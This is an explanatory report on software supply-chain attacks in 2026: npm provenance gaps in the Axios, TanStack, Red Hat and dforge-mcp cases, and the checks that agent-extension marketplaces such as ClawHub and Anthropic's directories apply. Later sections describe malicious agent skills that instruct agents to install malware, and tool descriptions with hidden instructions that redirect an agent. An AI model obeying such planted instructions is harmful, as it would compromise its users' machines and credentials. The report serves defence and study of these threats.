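The attackers who hijacked the Cyberhaven and Trust Wallet extensions uploaded their own packages without having to change either publisher's source repository. Build provenance can expose such an upload because a package built elsewhere lacks a genuine record from the project's build system. The record was missing when someone hijacked the JavaScript library Axios in March 2026, but few users had software that would have detected this. Later that year, attackers repeatedly published malware with valid provenance through projects' own build workflows.

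### What do the SLSA levels guarantee?

npm and PyPI don't build the packages they distribute. Maintainers build them on their own computers or on a hosted service and upload the finished file. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, contrast this with Debian, a Linux distribution that builds packages itself and so knows how it made each one.

On npm and PyPI, a provenance record has to supply that knowledge, and how reliable it is depends on the platform that runs the build. SLSA's *Build* defines three levels:

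| Level | What the build platform must do | What this protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Produce a record of how it built the package | Mistakes only, because the record is trivial to forge |
| 2 | Run as a hosted service that generates and signs the record itself | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | Also isolate builds from one another and keep the signing secret away from the build's own steps | Tampering during the build |

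At SLSA level 2, a thief who has only Mira's npm password can't produce a provenance record that names her repository, because the build service signs records only for builds it ran. But a build often downloads and runs other people's code, and level 2 doesn't require the platform to isolate that code. According to SLSA, defeating level 2 takes a deliberate attack, "though this may be easy to perform".

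Level 3 adds the requirement that malicious code running in one of Mira's builds must not be able to contaminate her next release or sign something else in the project's name. The code could still compromise the build it runs in.

### Axios: the missing record

Axios, a package that helps programs make web requests, has 101 million downloads a week, according to Willison's *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* (2026). On 31 March 2026, an attacker used a maintainer's npm account to publish two malicious versions, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4. Both brought in an extra package that gave the attacker remote control of the user's computer. The attack lasted about three hours, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026). The maintainer had two-factor authentication turned on. The project's post-mortem, shared on a security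 mailing list by Solar Designer (2026), describes elaborate social engineering with impersonation.

npm's public data showed that the project had published the previous version, 1.14.0, through trusted publishing. For 1.14.1, the data showed a direct upload from the maintainer's account, with a new email address. Anyone who compared the two entries could have seen the change.

The other malicious version, 0.30.4, was harder to spot. Axios still published its older 0.x line with a long-lived token, so neither 0.30.4 nor the genuine 0.30.3 had provenance, and only the email address was different.

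npm's own installer didn't make the comparison. VentureBeat reports that no gate rejected a release for lacking the provenance that earlier ones had. The first infection came 89 seconds after publication, and the security company Socket flagged the release within six minutes.

A setting in pnpm, another program for installing npm packages, could have protected its users. The setting, available since November 2025 but off by default, refuses any release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro (2026) replayed this rule in *A Difference Without a Distinction* and found that it blocks both malicious versions. It catches 0.30.4 only because it compares each release with all earlier versions of the package, rather than just those in the 0.x line.

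Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) calls npm's trusted publishing a "risky illusion". Trusted publishing didn't stop this attack, because npm still accepted direct uploads from the account. But it did leave a difference in the public data that could have revealed the attack.

An attacker who expected pnpm's rule might well have avoided it. Santos-Grueiro judges that whoever held the Axios account could have replaced the project's trusted publisher. Across 12 reconstructed attacks with stolen credentials, the rule flags 17 of 41 malicious releases, but the attackers already had enough access to get 15 of those 17 past it. These results may therefore overstate how well the rule would work if it were widely used.

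### How many attacks would a missing record reveal?

A missing provenance record is a warning sign only if earlier releases had one. Santos-Grueiro examined npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026 and found 1,654 established packages that attackers had taken over. Only 289 (17.5%) had provenance or a trusted publisher before the attack. That percentage is uncertain, with a range of 6.5% to 43.9%, because a few large campaigns dominate the data. At most 12% of the malicious versions would have triggered pnpm's rule.

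In March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that connects programs to language models. Users downloaded them 119,000 times before PyPI quarantined the package, according to *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)* (Larson, 2026). The project adopted attestations only afterwards, so pnpm's rule, applied to PyPI, would have had no earlier attestations to compare the malicious versions with.

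Provenance can help an investigation even when it doesn't prevent the attack. In 2024 attackers published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a computer-vision package on PyPI, two through the project's own workflow and two with an API token that nobody had revoked. Only the token uploads lacked the usual attestations. *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* (Martin-Jones) reports that the project's trusted publishing and attestations let responders audit the malicious activity during and after the incident.

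False alarms are the main drawback of the rule, because honest maintainers sometimes publish by hand. With the setting on, pnpm could not install the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, or of 76 of 997 recently updated ones. Fourteen of the 16 failures among the popular packages were caused by semver 6.3.1, a 2023 security fix that a maintainer published by hand for an older version line. pnpm reports that release as a "possible package takeover".

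Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public repositories that use the setting, and 994 of them exempt semver 6.3.1. Exempting a single reviewed version does little harm, but 290 repositories exempt whole packages. Exempting all of Axios would have let in the malicious version.

Maintainers can also avoid these blocks by publishing through their usual workflow. In April 2026, the developers of uuid, a library for generating identifiers, published a security fix by hand, and pnpm blocked it. Five days later they released the fix again through that workflow, and pnpm accepted it.

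### TanStack: valid records on malicious packages

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for web applications. This took six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Each package received two malicious versions, according to GitLab. The malware stole credentials, which helped it reach packages from other publishers, including the AI company Mistral. It also led to OpenAI's second certificate replacement and the Nx Console attack. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* links the TanStack attack to a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud, which had been active since 29 April.

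All 84 versions had valid attestations that named TanStack's real repository, release workflow and main branch. The attackers' code ran inside the release build and used the identity the build service had given that build, so they did not need to forge anything. SLSA's analysis concludes that the attestations accurately recorded a compromised build.

Three protections had failed:

- TanStack's repository settings let an outsider's code run with the project's authority.
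- The build service let one build contaminate files that a later release build used.
- Code inside the release build could reach the credential that identified the workflow.

Several reports described the packages as having "valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations". The signatures were valid, but the builds did not meet level 3. A level describes how well the platform isolates its builds, which a signature check can't verify. npm's built-in provenance reaches level 2, and the build platform behind TanStack's releases lacked the isolation that level 3 requires. The attack is therefore evidence of what level 2 fails to prevent, but it didn't test level 3.

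According to SLSA, a level 3 platform would have prevented this attack. The project has an interest in recommending its own standard, but its conclusion follows because level 3 requires platforms to isolate builds and protect signing secrets, and the attackers relied on failures of both.

Level 3 would not have corrected TanStack's repository settings, so an outsider could still have run code there and perhaps stolen other credentials, such as a publishing token. It also wouldn't help if a maintainer approved malicious source code, because an isolated platform would still build the malware. On GitHub, projects currently reach level 3 by calling a shared workflow that they don't write themselves. SLSA notes that this moves trust from each developer to whoever controls the shared workflow.

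Users couldn't have detected the attack by checking for the expected repository, workflow and build service, because all three were correct. However, both build runs ended in failure, yet packages appeared on npm while they were running. Standard verification tools don't check for this, but an alert for it could have revealed the attack within minutes. TanStack had no internal alerts and learned of the compromise from a third party, according to devtake, which quotes the project's post-mortem.

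### Later attacks with valid provenance

On 1 June 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of more than 30 npm packages from Red Hat, the Linux company. The malicious versions had valid provenance. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026), an early analysis, explains that npm's trusted publishing checks the repository and the name of the workflow file, but not the branch (a separate line of development within a repository). Red Hat's main branch required review, which the attacker did not bypass. But the company apparently hadn't used an optional setting that limits which branches may publish, so the attacker could publish from a temporary branch instead.

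The attestations recorded the temporary branch correctly, so a user's software could in principle have rejected the packages, but such a check often flags ordinary releases too. Santos-Grueiro tested a rule that raises an alert whenever any part of the signing identity changes, including the branch or version tag. It flagged 75.8% of packages that had at least two suitable releases, largely because many projects release each version from a new tag. Ignoring branches and tags cut the share to 13.9%, but the rule would then have missed Red Hat's temporary branch.

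In August, attackers published ten malicious versions of OpenAPI React Query Codegen, a code generator for web developers. All ten had valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

The next documented case involved an agent extension, dforge-mcp, which is an MCP server distributed through npm. On 9 September, someone used a maintainer's account to publish a malicious version. It remained the latest release for about 35 minutes. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the security company CloudSEK's finding that the attacker could already change the project's source repository, and that the project's workflow built and published the altered code with a valid attestation. The release would pass npm's signature check. CloudSEK found no flaw in npm or GitHub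 that the attacker had exploited, and no evidence that any organization had been harmed.

The malware ran when a user started the MCP server, not when they installed it, so disabling install scripts wouldn't have stopped it. npm version 12 disables them by default, which blocks a common way for malicious packages to run, but anyone who adds an MCP server to an agent presumably intends to start it.

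| Case in 2026 | Provenance of the malicious release | What failed | Would level 3 have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, March | Missing | Control of a maintainer's account | No, the attacker bypassed the project's build |
| TanStack, May | Valid | Isolation of builds and credentials | Yes, by the route the attackers used |
| Red Hat, June | Valid, but from a temporary branch | Limits on where releases may come from | Probably not |
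| dforge-mcp, September | Valid | Control of the source repository | No |

(SLSA made the judgement about TanStack. The others follow from what level 3 requires.)

### SlugFest: trust in a name

Trusted publishing also had a flaw, which the security company Bloom named SlugFest. npm recorded the registered repository only by its name, although GitHub gives each repository a permanent number. If the maintainer later renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could claim the old name and npm would trust the stranger's repository. A release from it would have a valid attestation.

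*npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined downloads a month. That averages only several hundred downloads per package, so the flaw mostly affected minor packages. Bloom's count excludes the abandoned names that GitHub withholds from reuse. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw.

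Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June 2026, and GitHub, which owns npm, announced a change on 2 October. The first successful release now ties the package to the repository's permanent identity. A trusted publisher that a maintainer sets up but doesn't use expires after 48 hours, as The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) also reports. Zorz notes that GitHub didn't say in its statement whether packages that had published before the change received the same protection.

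### How many packages have provenance, and who checks it?

Until recently, developers rarely signed packages unless a registry required it. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, measured how often developers signed what they published in 2023. Maven Central, the main registry for Java, requires signatures, and 97.1% of its files had one. The share was 1.0% on Docker Hub, which distributes packaged applications, 0.2% on PyPI and 0.1% on Hugging Face, which distributes AI models.

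Many of the signatures didn't verify, usually because the public key was missing, expired or otherwise unusable. Only 72.9% of Maven Central's signatures were good, and about 71% of all its files had a working signature. On PyPI, which dropped its old signature system in May 2023, fewer than half of the signatures were good. In the study, registry rules affected how much developers signed, but news of major attacks made no measurable difference.

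Keyless signing and trusted publishing have since made provenance easier to produce. Estimates of its use vary widely because they count different things:

| What was counted | Share with provenance |
|---|---|
| Latest version of each package on npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems, 2026 | 2.0–6.6%, depending on the registry |
| Files uploaded to PyPI in 2025 | 17% |
| Random npm packages with regular releases, 2026 | 25.9% |
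| Popular npm packages with regular releases, 2026 | 51.4% |

The lowest figures come from Solarin and colleagues, who counted whole registries, including abandoned packages. PyPI (2025) counted uploads, which gives more weight to active projects. Santos-Grueiro's npm samples, in the last two rows, contain only a little over a hundred packages each. The figures suggest that provenance is now common among the most used packages but still rare across registries as a whole.

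Much less is known about how many users check provenance, and no public figure seems to exist for the share of installs in which anyone verifies the source. npm offers a command that verifies signatures and attestations, but users have to run it themselves. pnpm's setting is also optional. At least 4,516 repositories use it, not counting private ones, which don't show up in a search. The setting checks only what kind of evidence a release has, not whether that evidence names the right repository.

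AI agents could make this problem worse because they also install packages. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. A person is unlikely to look up the origin of each package.

A user who does look at the source may also read the wrong code. Solarin and colleagues found that a provenance record sometimes names the source version that started the workflow, even though the workflow changed the source before building the package. This happens in legitimate projects, for instance when a workflow updates the version number. The record still identifies the repository, but reviewing the named version doesn't necessarily show what went into the package.

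### Trusted publishing in practice

According to Larson, six major package registries now support trusted publishing, including npm, PyPI and the main registries for Rust and Ruby. On PyPI, more than 50,000 projects use it, and it accounted for over 20% of uploads in 2025.

A project gets the full benefit of trusted publishing only if it also blocks uploads that use a token, which npm lets maintainers do. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, that setting would have stopped the 20 malicious releases that attackers published with a stolen token, but none of the 21 they published from a hijacked account. Until September 2026, npm allowed only one trusted publisher per package, and GitHub acknowledges that some maintainers kept a token for releases that publisher couldn't cover. This may be why Axios still had a token for its older release line.

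Without tokens, attackers have more reason to go after GitHub accounts. BoostSecurity quotes a researcher who said trusted publishing "just turns GitHub PATs into the new npm token". A PAT is a personal access token, a stored credential for a GitHub account. The Red Hat and dforge-mcp cases support this objection, since access to the repository was enough to publish in both. But trusted publishing removes a credential that attackers can copy and use from anywhere, and it forces them to leave a public record of what they built.

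GitHub has fixed several of the weaknesses behind the 2026 attacks. Since June, less trusted workflows can no longer alter the stored files that release builds reuse, which blocks a route like the one used in the TanStack attack. npm also freezes publishing from high-impact accounts for 72 hours after someone changes the account's email address or uses a recovery code. That might have stopped the Axios attacker, who had changed the email address on the account.

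Staged publishing, available since May, goes further by requiring a maintainer to approve each release with a second authentication factor. BoostSecurity believes this would have stopped the attack on Red Hat's packages, and it would also have interrupted TanStack's automatic releases. The protection depends on the maintainer noticing that a release is unexpected, and an attacker who fully controls the maintainer's npm account could approve the release too. On 3 September, GitHub recommended that projects let their workflows propose releases but not publish them directly. The malicious version of dforge-mcp was published six days later without needing anyone's approval.

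## What do marketplaces for agent extensions check today?

dforge-mcp reached its users through npm, a general package registry. Some agent makers also run marketplaces just for agent extensions, where they can check things that a package registry ignores, such as the sentences in a SKILL.md file. In November 2026 the main protection there was an automated scan. ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw's skills and plugins, scanned submissions before listing them, and so did Anthropic. The official MCP Registry mainly checked whether publishers were entitled to the names they used. ClawHub, the Registry and Anthropic's directory of MCP servers did not require authors to sign their extensions.

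### The controls compared

Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and PulseMCP back the official MCP Registry, a central list of public MCP servers. The Model Context Protocol project still labels the registry a preview. Anthropic also has its own Connectors Directory, which lists MCP servers (the company calls them connectors), and a community marketplace of plugins for Claude Code, its coding agent.

The table describes ClawHub and Anthropic's connectors as of November 2026. The Registry column combines requirements from January 2026 with undated guides, and Anthropic's plugin documentation is also undated. "Not established" means that a control may or may not exist. Almost every entry for Docker's MCP catalog and the directories of GitHub, Google and OpenAI is marked this way, so their column is not evidence that they lack controls.

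| | ClawHub | Official MCP Registry | Anthropic's connectors | Anthropic's community plugins | Docker, GitHub, Google, OpenAI (late 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher identity | GitHub sign-in; a plugin's name must match its owner | GitHub account or web domain that matches the server's name | Paid Claude plan; no proof of domain ownership | Paid Claude plan | Not established |
| Signing or attestation | Not required; trusted publishing optional for plugins, unavailable for skills | Not among the requirements | Not among the requirements | Not established | Not established |
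| Automated scanning | Before publication | No malware scan among the requirements | Before listing, for policy compliance | Before listing | Not established |
| Human review | For some holds and disputes | Not established | For some listings | Not established | Not established |
| Version pinning | Users can freeze an installed skill | Not established | Fixes the server's address, not its code | Fixed source commit | Not established |
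| Updates | Each release goes through the checks | Not established | The provider can change the running server | Through Anthropic's review pipeline | Not established |
| Removal | ClawHub can hide releases and ban publishers | Not established | If the listing breaks Anthropic's policy | If the listing breaks Anthropic's policy | Not established |
| At installation | Refuses malicious releases, displays other findings | Not established | Displays a label | Fetches the scanned commit | Not established |

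GitHub's MCP registry takes its records from the official registry, according to a diagram by the software company StackOne. The official naming rules should therefore apply to those records, whatever else GitHub checks.

### Who may use a name?

Suppose Mira turns her invoice skill into an MCP server. The Model Context Protocol project lets her prove her right to a name in two ways. If she signs in with the GitHub account "mira", the server's name has to start with io.github.mira. If she controls the domain example.com, she can use names that start with com.example.

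To prove that she controls the domain, Mira generates a key pair and publishes the public key at a fixed address on her website, as Model Context Protocol's *Registry CLI Tool* explains. She then logs in to the Registry with the private key. Code signing uses the same kind of keys, but Mira doesn't sign any file here, so Tomas has nothing to check his download against.

The Registry stores only a description of each server, while the code stays on npm or another package registry, so a second check is needed to connect the two. On npm, the package has to contain the server's Registry name, according to the Model Context Protocol project. Mira can't list somebody else's package as hers, because she can't add her server's name to it. The Registry also accepts packages only from trusted public registries, according to a copy of its requirements published by Glama (2026).

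These checks make it harder to impersonate a known publisher, but they wouldn't have stopped the attack on dforge-mcp, because someone who controls the real maintainer's account can keep the server's name in the package.

Remote servers get less protection. The Registry verifies that the publisher controls the name but not that they control the server's web address, as the Model Context Protocol project acknowledges. A record with a verified name could therefore point to someone else's server.

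Anthropic doesn't require proof of domain ownership for its Connectors Directory, a difference from the Registry that Anthropic itself points out. Anyone on a paid Claude plan can submit a connector, except on Team and Enterprise plans, where only an owner of the organization's account can. Under Anthropic's review criteria, the server's domain should match the service, and the server must call the publisher's own interfaces or ones it may legitimately pass on. A reviewer could catch an impostor by applying these criteria, but most of the checking is automated unless Anthropic selects the listing for closer review.

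### Which copy did the operator check?

Anthropic says its community plugin marketplace records a fixed commit for each plugin so that users get the code Anthropic scanned. A commit is a saved state of a source repository, identified by a hash that depends on the files and their history. Installation fetches the scanned commit rather than the latest code, according to a copy of Anthropic's README for the marketplace. If a thief changed Mira's repository the next day, Tomas would still get the version that Anthropic had scanned.

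Installing from a commit also avoids the problem behind the Axios attack, where the package on npm didn't come from the project's usual build. Users install the source itself, so there is no separate package for an attacker to replace. However, the commit pins only the files in the repository, not code the plugin downloads later or a remote server it connects to.

Docker's catalog offers MCP servers as container images, which package a program with the libraries it needs. The signature covers the image's digest, a hash of its contents, and its meaning depends on who signed. A publisher's signature on a finished image is like Mira's on her archive, but a catalog operator that builds the image itself from a fixed commit can also vouch for how it was built. It is not established which of these Docker requires, or whether its software checks the signature before starting a server.

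A third method is to sign the packaged extension as a single file, as Mira did with her archive. This would suit the MCP Bundle, a package format for local MCP servers, but Anthropic's directory no longer accepts bundles, and Anthropic tells authors to put local servers in plugins. The connectors the directory does accept run on their providers' computers, so users receive no package whose signature they could check.

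According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, ClawHub asks plugin authors to state the source repository and the exact commit. They can also set up trusted publishing after uploading the first version by other means. Skills don't have that option yet, so automated workflows have to publish them with a stored token, according to OpenClaw's *CLI*. Attackers have repeatedly stolen this kind of credential from package maintainers. Anyone who stole the token could upload a new version of the victim's skill, which would then have to pass ClawHub's scan.

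### How ClawHub's rules changed in 2026

OpenClaw's *ClawHub* (2026) describes a registry where, in early February, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill. The registry relied on its users to find problems and automatically hid a skill after more than three reports.

That month ClawHub started sending every new skill to VirusTotal. The service looked up the skill's hash and, if it found no existing analysis, used a language model to describe what the code did. ClawHub automatically approved skills with a "benign" verdict, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked malicious ones. It also planned to rescan all active skills daily. The scan ran after publication, so users may have been able to download a malicious skill before the verdict arrived. OpenClaw warned that the scan was "not a silver bullet", because a harmful instruction in ordinary language doesn't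 match any virus signature.

The minimum account age also went up. A how-to guide on ClawHub from that spring quotes an error message requiring a GitHub account at least 14 days old. An attacker can easily meet such a rule by opening accounts early, and the group behind ShadyPanda waited years before abusing its browser extensions. Release notes from OpenClaw (2026) show that ClawHub was still looking up account ages in June. Its publishing rules from November don't give a minimum, so the current one is unclear.

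By the end of May, ClawHub was checking skills before they entered its catalog. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, 2026) describes three scanners whose results went to ClawScan, ClawHub's own review system. VirusTotal looked for known malware, a static analysis searched for dangerous patterns in code and text, and Nvidia's SkillSpector assessed a skill's instructions and the capabilities it requested. ClawScan, which mostly used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, combined their findings with information about the skill's origin and rated each skill clean, suspicious or malicious. The three scanners rarely flagged the same skills.

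ClawHub now checks whether a publisher has the right to use a name prefix. A plugin called @openclaw/invoices, for example, can come only from someone with publishing rights for the owner "openclaw". ClawHub also rejects "official", "trusted" and "verified" as topic labels for skills. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that publishers were using prefixes that belonged to others. According to an AI-generated news brief, DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, the security company Manifold Security found 23 listings among 1,508 that posed as official OpenClaw or ClawHub products. There was no evidence that they contained malicious code. The brief adds that ClawHub tightened its naming rules on 17 June and had removed the listings by 19 June.

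Since at least November, ClawHub has kept new releases out of search, and normally blocked their download, until they pass its security checks. It doesn't publish a release if the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or time out, so attackers no longer benefit when a scan fails.

OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists three parts of an audit: SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G scanner, and ClawScan's own analysis. It no longer lists VirusTotal. The audit mainly checks whether a skill's name, description, requested access and content are consistent with each other. For example, an invoice skill that requested the user's browser passwords would stand out. ClawHub rejects any skill that contains compiled Python files, because A.I.G can't yet inspect them.

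All of this is based on reading the skill. According to an audit page on ClawHub, ClawScan doesn't execute skills, so it can't observe what an agent does after following their instructions.

ClawHub also checks publishers for signs of abuse every day and warns those who reach its threshold for a ban. If they are still above the threshold at the first check after the warning's deadline, ClawHub may act against their accounts automatically, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*.

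ClawHub now examines content much more closely than it did in February, but its identity check has changed little. A publisher still needs only a GitHub account, which can be anonymous, so a banned publisher can return more easily than under the certificate authorities' passport checks.

### What do Anthropic's labels mean?

Anthropic scans each connector for compliance with its policies and lists it as "Community" by default. Its criteria cover harms that checking a signature could not detect. For example, Anthropic rejects tool descriptions that contain hidden instructions, interfere with other tools or direct Claude to fetch instructions from elsewhere.

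Publishers must also declare whether each tool only reads data or can change or delete it. Claude may run read-only tools without asking the user each time, but it always asks before running a destructive one, so the user's protection depends partly on what the publisher declares. Labeling a tool read-only when it deletes records would break the rules, but it isn't clear whether the automatic scan would detect the false label.

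Anthropic labels some connectors "Verified" after reviewers have tested each tool. It automatically selects connectors for this review from listings that seem highly useful to its customers, so a risky but little-used connector may never get it. Anthropic says that "Verification isn't a security audit" and that tools run the same way under either label. "Verified" is therefore closer to the "Featured" badge that Clean Master had in the Chrome Web Store than to a security clearance.

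Organizations that use Claude can also share skills and plugins among their own members. Anthropic opened this feature to its Team plans, which cover 2 to 150 people, in February 2026. In August it began scanning these add-ons for malicious code, but only for customers on the Enterprise plan, which has a minimum of 20 seats. Other customers have to read the code themselves. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) points out that a company of ten would have to pay for twice as many seats as it needs to get the scan.

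### Does the agent enforce the result?

A scan protects users more reliably if the agent acts on the verdict than if it only displays it. OpenClaw does one or the other, depending on the verdict. When a user installs a community skill from ClawHub, OpenClaw first checks the verdict and refuses any release that ClawHub has blocked or found malicious. If the verdict is "Review", OpenClaw prints a summary with a link to the details and continues the installation, as OpenClaw's *Skills CLI* explains. The user would then have to read the message and interrupt or undo the installation.

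There are several exceptions:

- OpenClaw skips this check for skills from official publishers. If someone hijacked an official account, only ClawHub's check before publication would stand in the way.
- Users can force the installation of some skills hosted on GitHub before ClawHub has finished scanning them.
- Users can install skills from any Git repository, from a folder on their computer or from skills.sh, an outside catalog. OpenClaw marks those from skills.sh as not scanned by ClawHub but still installs them.

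An organization can add its own policy that blocks certain skills or requires users to type a skill's name before installing it despite a warning.

According to OpenClaw, it also compares newer plugin packages with the digest that ClawHub supplies. Because the digest doesn't come from the author, an attacker who controlled ClawHub could change both the package and the digest.

Tomas can pin a skill so that updates skip it. ClawHub also reserves the numbers of withdrawn versions so that publishers can't reuse them for different content. If a skill he has installed turns out to be malicious, ClawHub can hide the listing and ban the publisher. Its moderation rules don't mention a way to disable copies on users' computers, which Google can do with Chrome extensions.

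The label on Anthropic's connectors is only for display. If a provider changes the address in its listing, existing users stay connected to the old address until they remove the connector and add it again, so a changed listing can't silently redirect them.

### Signed skills and signed tool descriptions

Signing is the last step in the process that Koc and colleagues describe for ClawHub, but on 31 May 2026 it was "proposed, not yet implemented", and it is still absent from ClawHub's publishing rules from November. The step before it, a "skill card" that summarises the skill, is in use. OpenClaw can display the card, but it has to query ClawHub's server to find out whether a skill passes verification. If ClawHub signed its verdict along with the skill's hash, a user could check both even after getting the skill from another website, though the signature wouldn't make the verdict more accurate.

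Koc and colleagues, several of whom work at Nvidia, also cite the company's stricter model. Nvidia considers a skill trustworthy only after it has been scanned, reviewed, signed and documented in a skill card.

Independent developers offer tools for signing skills. One called *skillfn* scans a skill, signs it and gives its author a lasting identity that others can verify. It works with any agent that reads SKILL.md files. ClawHub's *OpenClaw Signet* page describes a simpler add-on that records the hashes of installed skills and alerts the user if a file changes. The page calls this signing, but a hash alone doesn't identify an author. ClawHub's audit rates the add-on as suspicious because of its sensitive or high-impact capabilities. ClawHub doesn't require publishers to use either tool.

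Signed tool descriptions would address a related weakness of MCP servers. A server describes its tools to the agent in ordinary language, and the agent may treat the description as instructions. If somebody changes the description after the user has approved the server, the agent's behaviour can change too. If descriptions were signed, the agent could store the author's key and reject any new description that wasn't validly signed with it.

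Neither the MCP Registry nor Anthropic's connector requirements call for authors to sign their tools' descriptions. The MCPShield tool that Bhardwaj describes comes closest, since it compares a server's configuration with a saved hash. A signature would cause fewer false alarms than the hash because it would accept the author's own changes, but it would also accept harmful changes by the author. A remote server could also change what a tool does without changing its signed description.

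## How much malware has been found among agent skills, and how good are the scanners?

ClawHub and Anthropic rely mainly on automated scans to keep malicious skills out. Published estimates of how many skills are malicious range from 0.16% to about 17%, largely because researchers looked in different places and counted different things. The scanners are also unreliable. In one recent benchmark, the best one caught 98% of the malicious skills but flagged almost a quarter of the harmless ones.

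### How many malicious skills have researchers found?

The highest figures come from ClawHub in February 2026, during an attack. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports an audit of all 2,857 skills then on the registry, which found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 appeared to belong to a single campaign. An OpenClaw agent worked on the audit and narrates the report, and the researcher Oren Yomtov checked every finding. The malicious skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube utilities, updaters and even ClawHub's own command-line program. They included instructions to install a "prerequisite" that was malware. On Macs it was AMOS, a stealer that is also common in Attigah and Igbe's collection. By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700.

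VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) also reported hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills early that month. Bitdefender put the malicious share at about 17%.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure, with 157 of 98,380 skills confirmed as malicious, or 0.16%. The skills, collected in January 2026, came from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two community registries that list skills found in public GitHub repositories.

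Two security companies' figures lie in between. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), a report by Snyk, confirmed 76 malicious payloads in 3,984 skills. ESET analysed about 900,000 skills and found more than 3,000 malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026).

| Who counted | Skills examined | Found malicious | Share |
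|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| Snyk, early 2026 | 3,984 | 76 payloads | 1.9% |
| ClawHub's automated verdicts, 31 May 2026 | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |
| ESET, first half of 2026 | About 900,000 | Over 3,000 | About 0.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |

(The ClawHub verdicts come from Koc and colleagues.)

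Much of the gap comes from one campaign. Without its 335 skills, Koi's first audit would have found only six malicious skills in 2,857, or 0.2%, which is close to the figures at the bottom of the table. An attacker can easily upload hundreds of near-identical skills, so the share of malicious listings depends heavily on how many copies a few people upload. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and its mirrors, and two accounts had published 569 of them. They also cite a report by the Chinese security company Antiy of a campaign that uploaded 1,184 malicious skills. Still, the 335 skills shouldn't simply be subtracted from Koi's count, because anyone who searched ClawHub that February could have come across them.

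The counts also depend on when they were made and whether they include updates. ClawHub's figure from May covers skills that were still public after months of scanning and removals, so it presumably leaves out most of what Koi found. ESET's *Security in AI agent platforms* describes an earlier scan of over 60,000 skills, 28% of which were updates to existing skills. If ESET's later total also includes updates, it counts some skills more than once.

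Some reports give only the number of malicious skills. For example, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a November report by the security company Acronis. As with the signed Windows malware, such a count can't be turned into a rate.

The shares in the table don't show how many people installed the malicious skills. One popular malicious skill does more harm than hundreds that nobody downloads. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that the security company Zenity found a single family of cloned skills with 1.7 million downloads. The number of victims may be smaller, because the attackers added the malicious code only after cloning the skills, and some of the downloads may have come before then.

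### How did Liu and colleagues confirm their 157 cases?

The researchers first searched each skill's instructions and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that collects passwords or sends data to an outside address. They also had a language model look for instructions that manipulate the agent. This left 4,287 suspicious skills.

They then ran every suspect skill in a sandbox that contained fake passwords and keys. They saw 762 skills do something suspicious, such as send a fake key to an outside server. Two researchers examined each of these by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the other 605 were legitimate programs, such as password managers and security-testing tools, whose normal work looks suspicious.

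One publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 malicious skills (54.1%). It impersonated 85 brands in 15 industries, including finance and healthcare. All its skills shared 26 identical lines, including assurances to users that their credentials would never be transmitted.

Liu and colleagues call their count a lower bound, but how far it falls below the true number is unclear. They rechecked 413 of their 4,130 unconfirmed suspects and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed, which would mean about 80 missed attacks among all 4,130. Another 93.2% of the sample contained "dormant triggers", code that didn't activate during the 60-second test. The paper doesn't establish how much of this code was harmful. If all of it was, the total would be about 4,000 skills, or 4% of the collection. The researchers also never ran the 94,093 skills that matched none of their patterns.

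The researchers reported all 157 skills to the registries, which had removed 147 by the time the paper was submitted and later removed or delisted the rest. They regard this as independent confirmation of their findings, but it is weaker evidence than that, because a registry has little reason to keep a skill that security researchers have called malicious. Delisting a skill also doesn't necessarily delete it, since these registries mainly index code stored on GitHub.

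### Malicious, vulnerable or just powerful?

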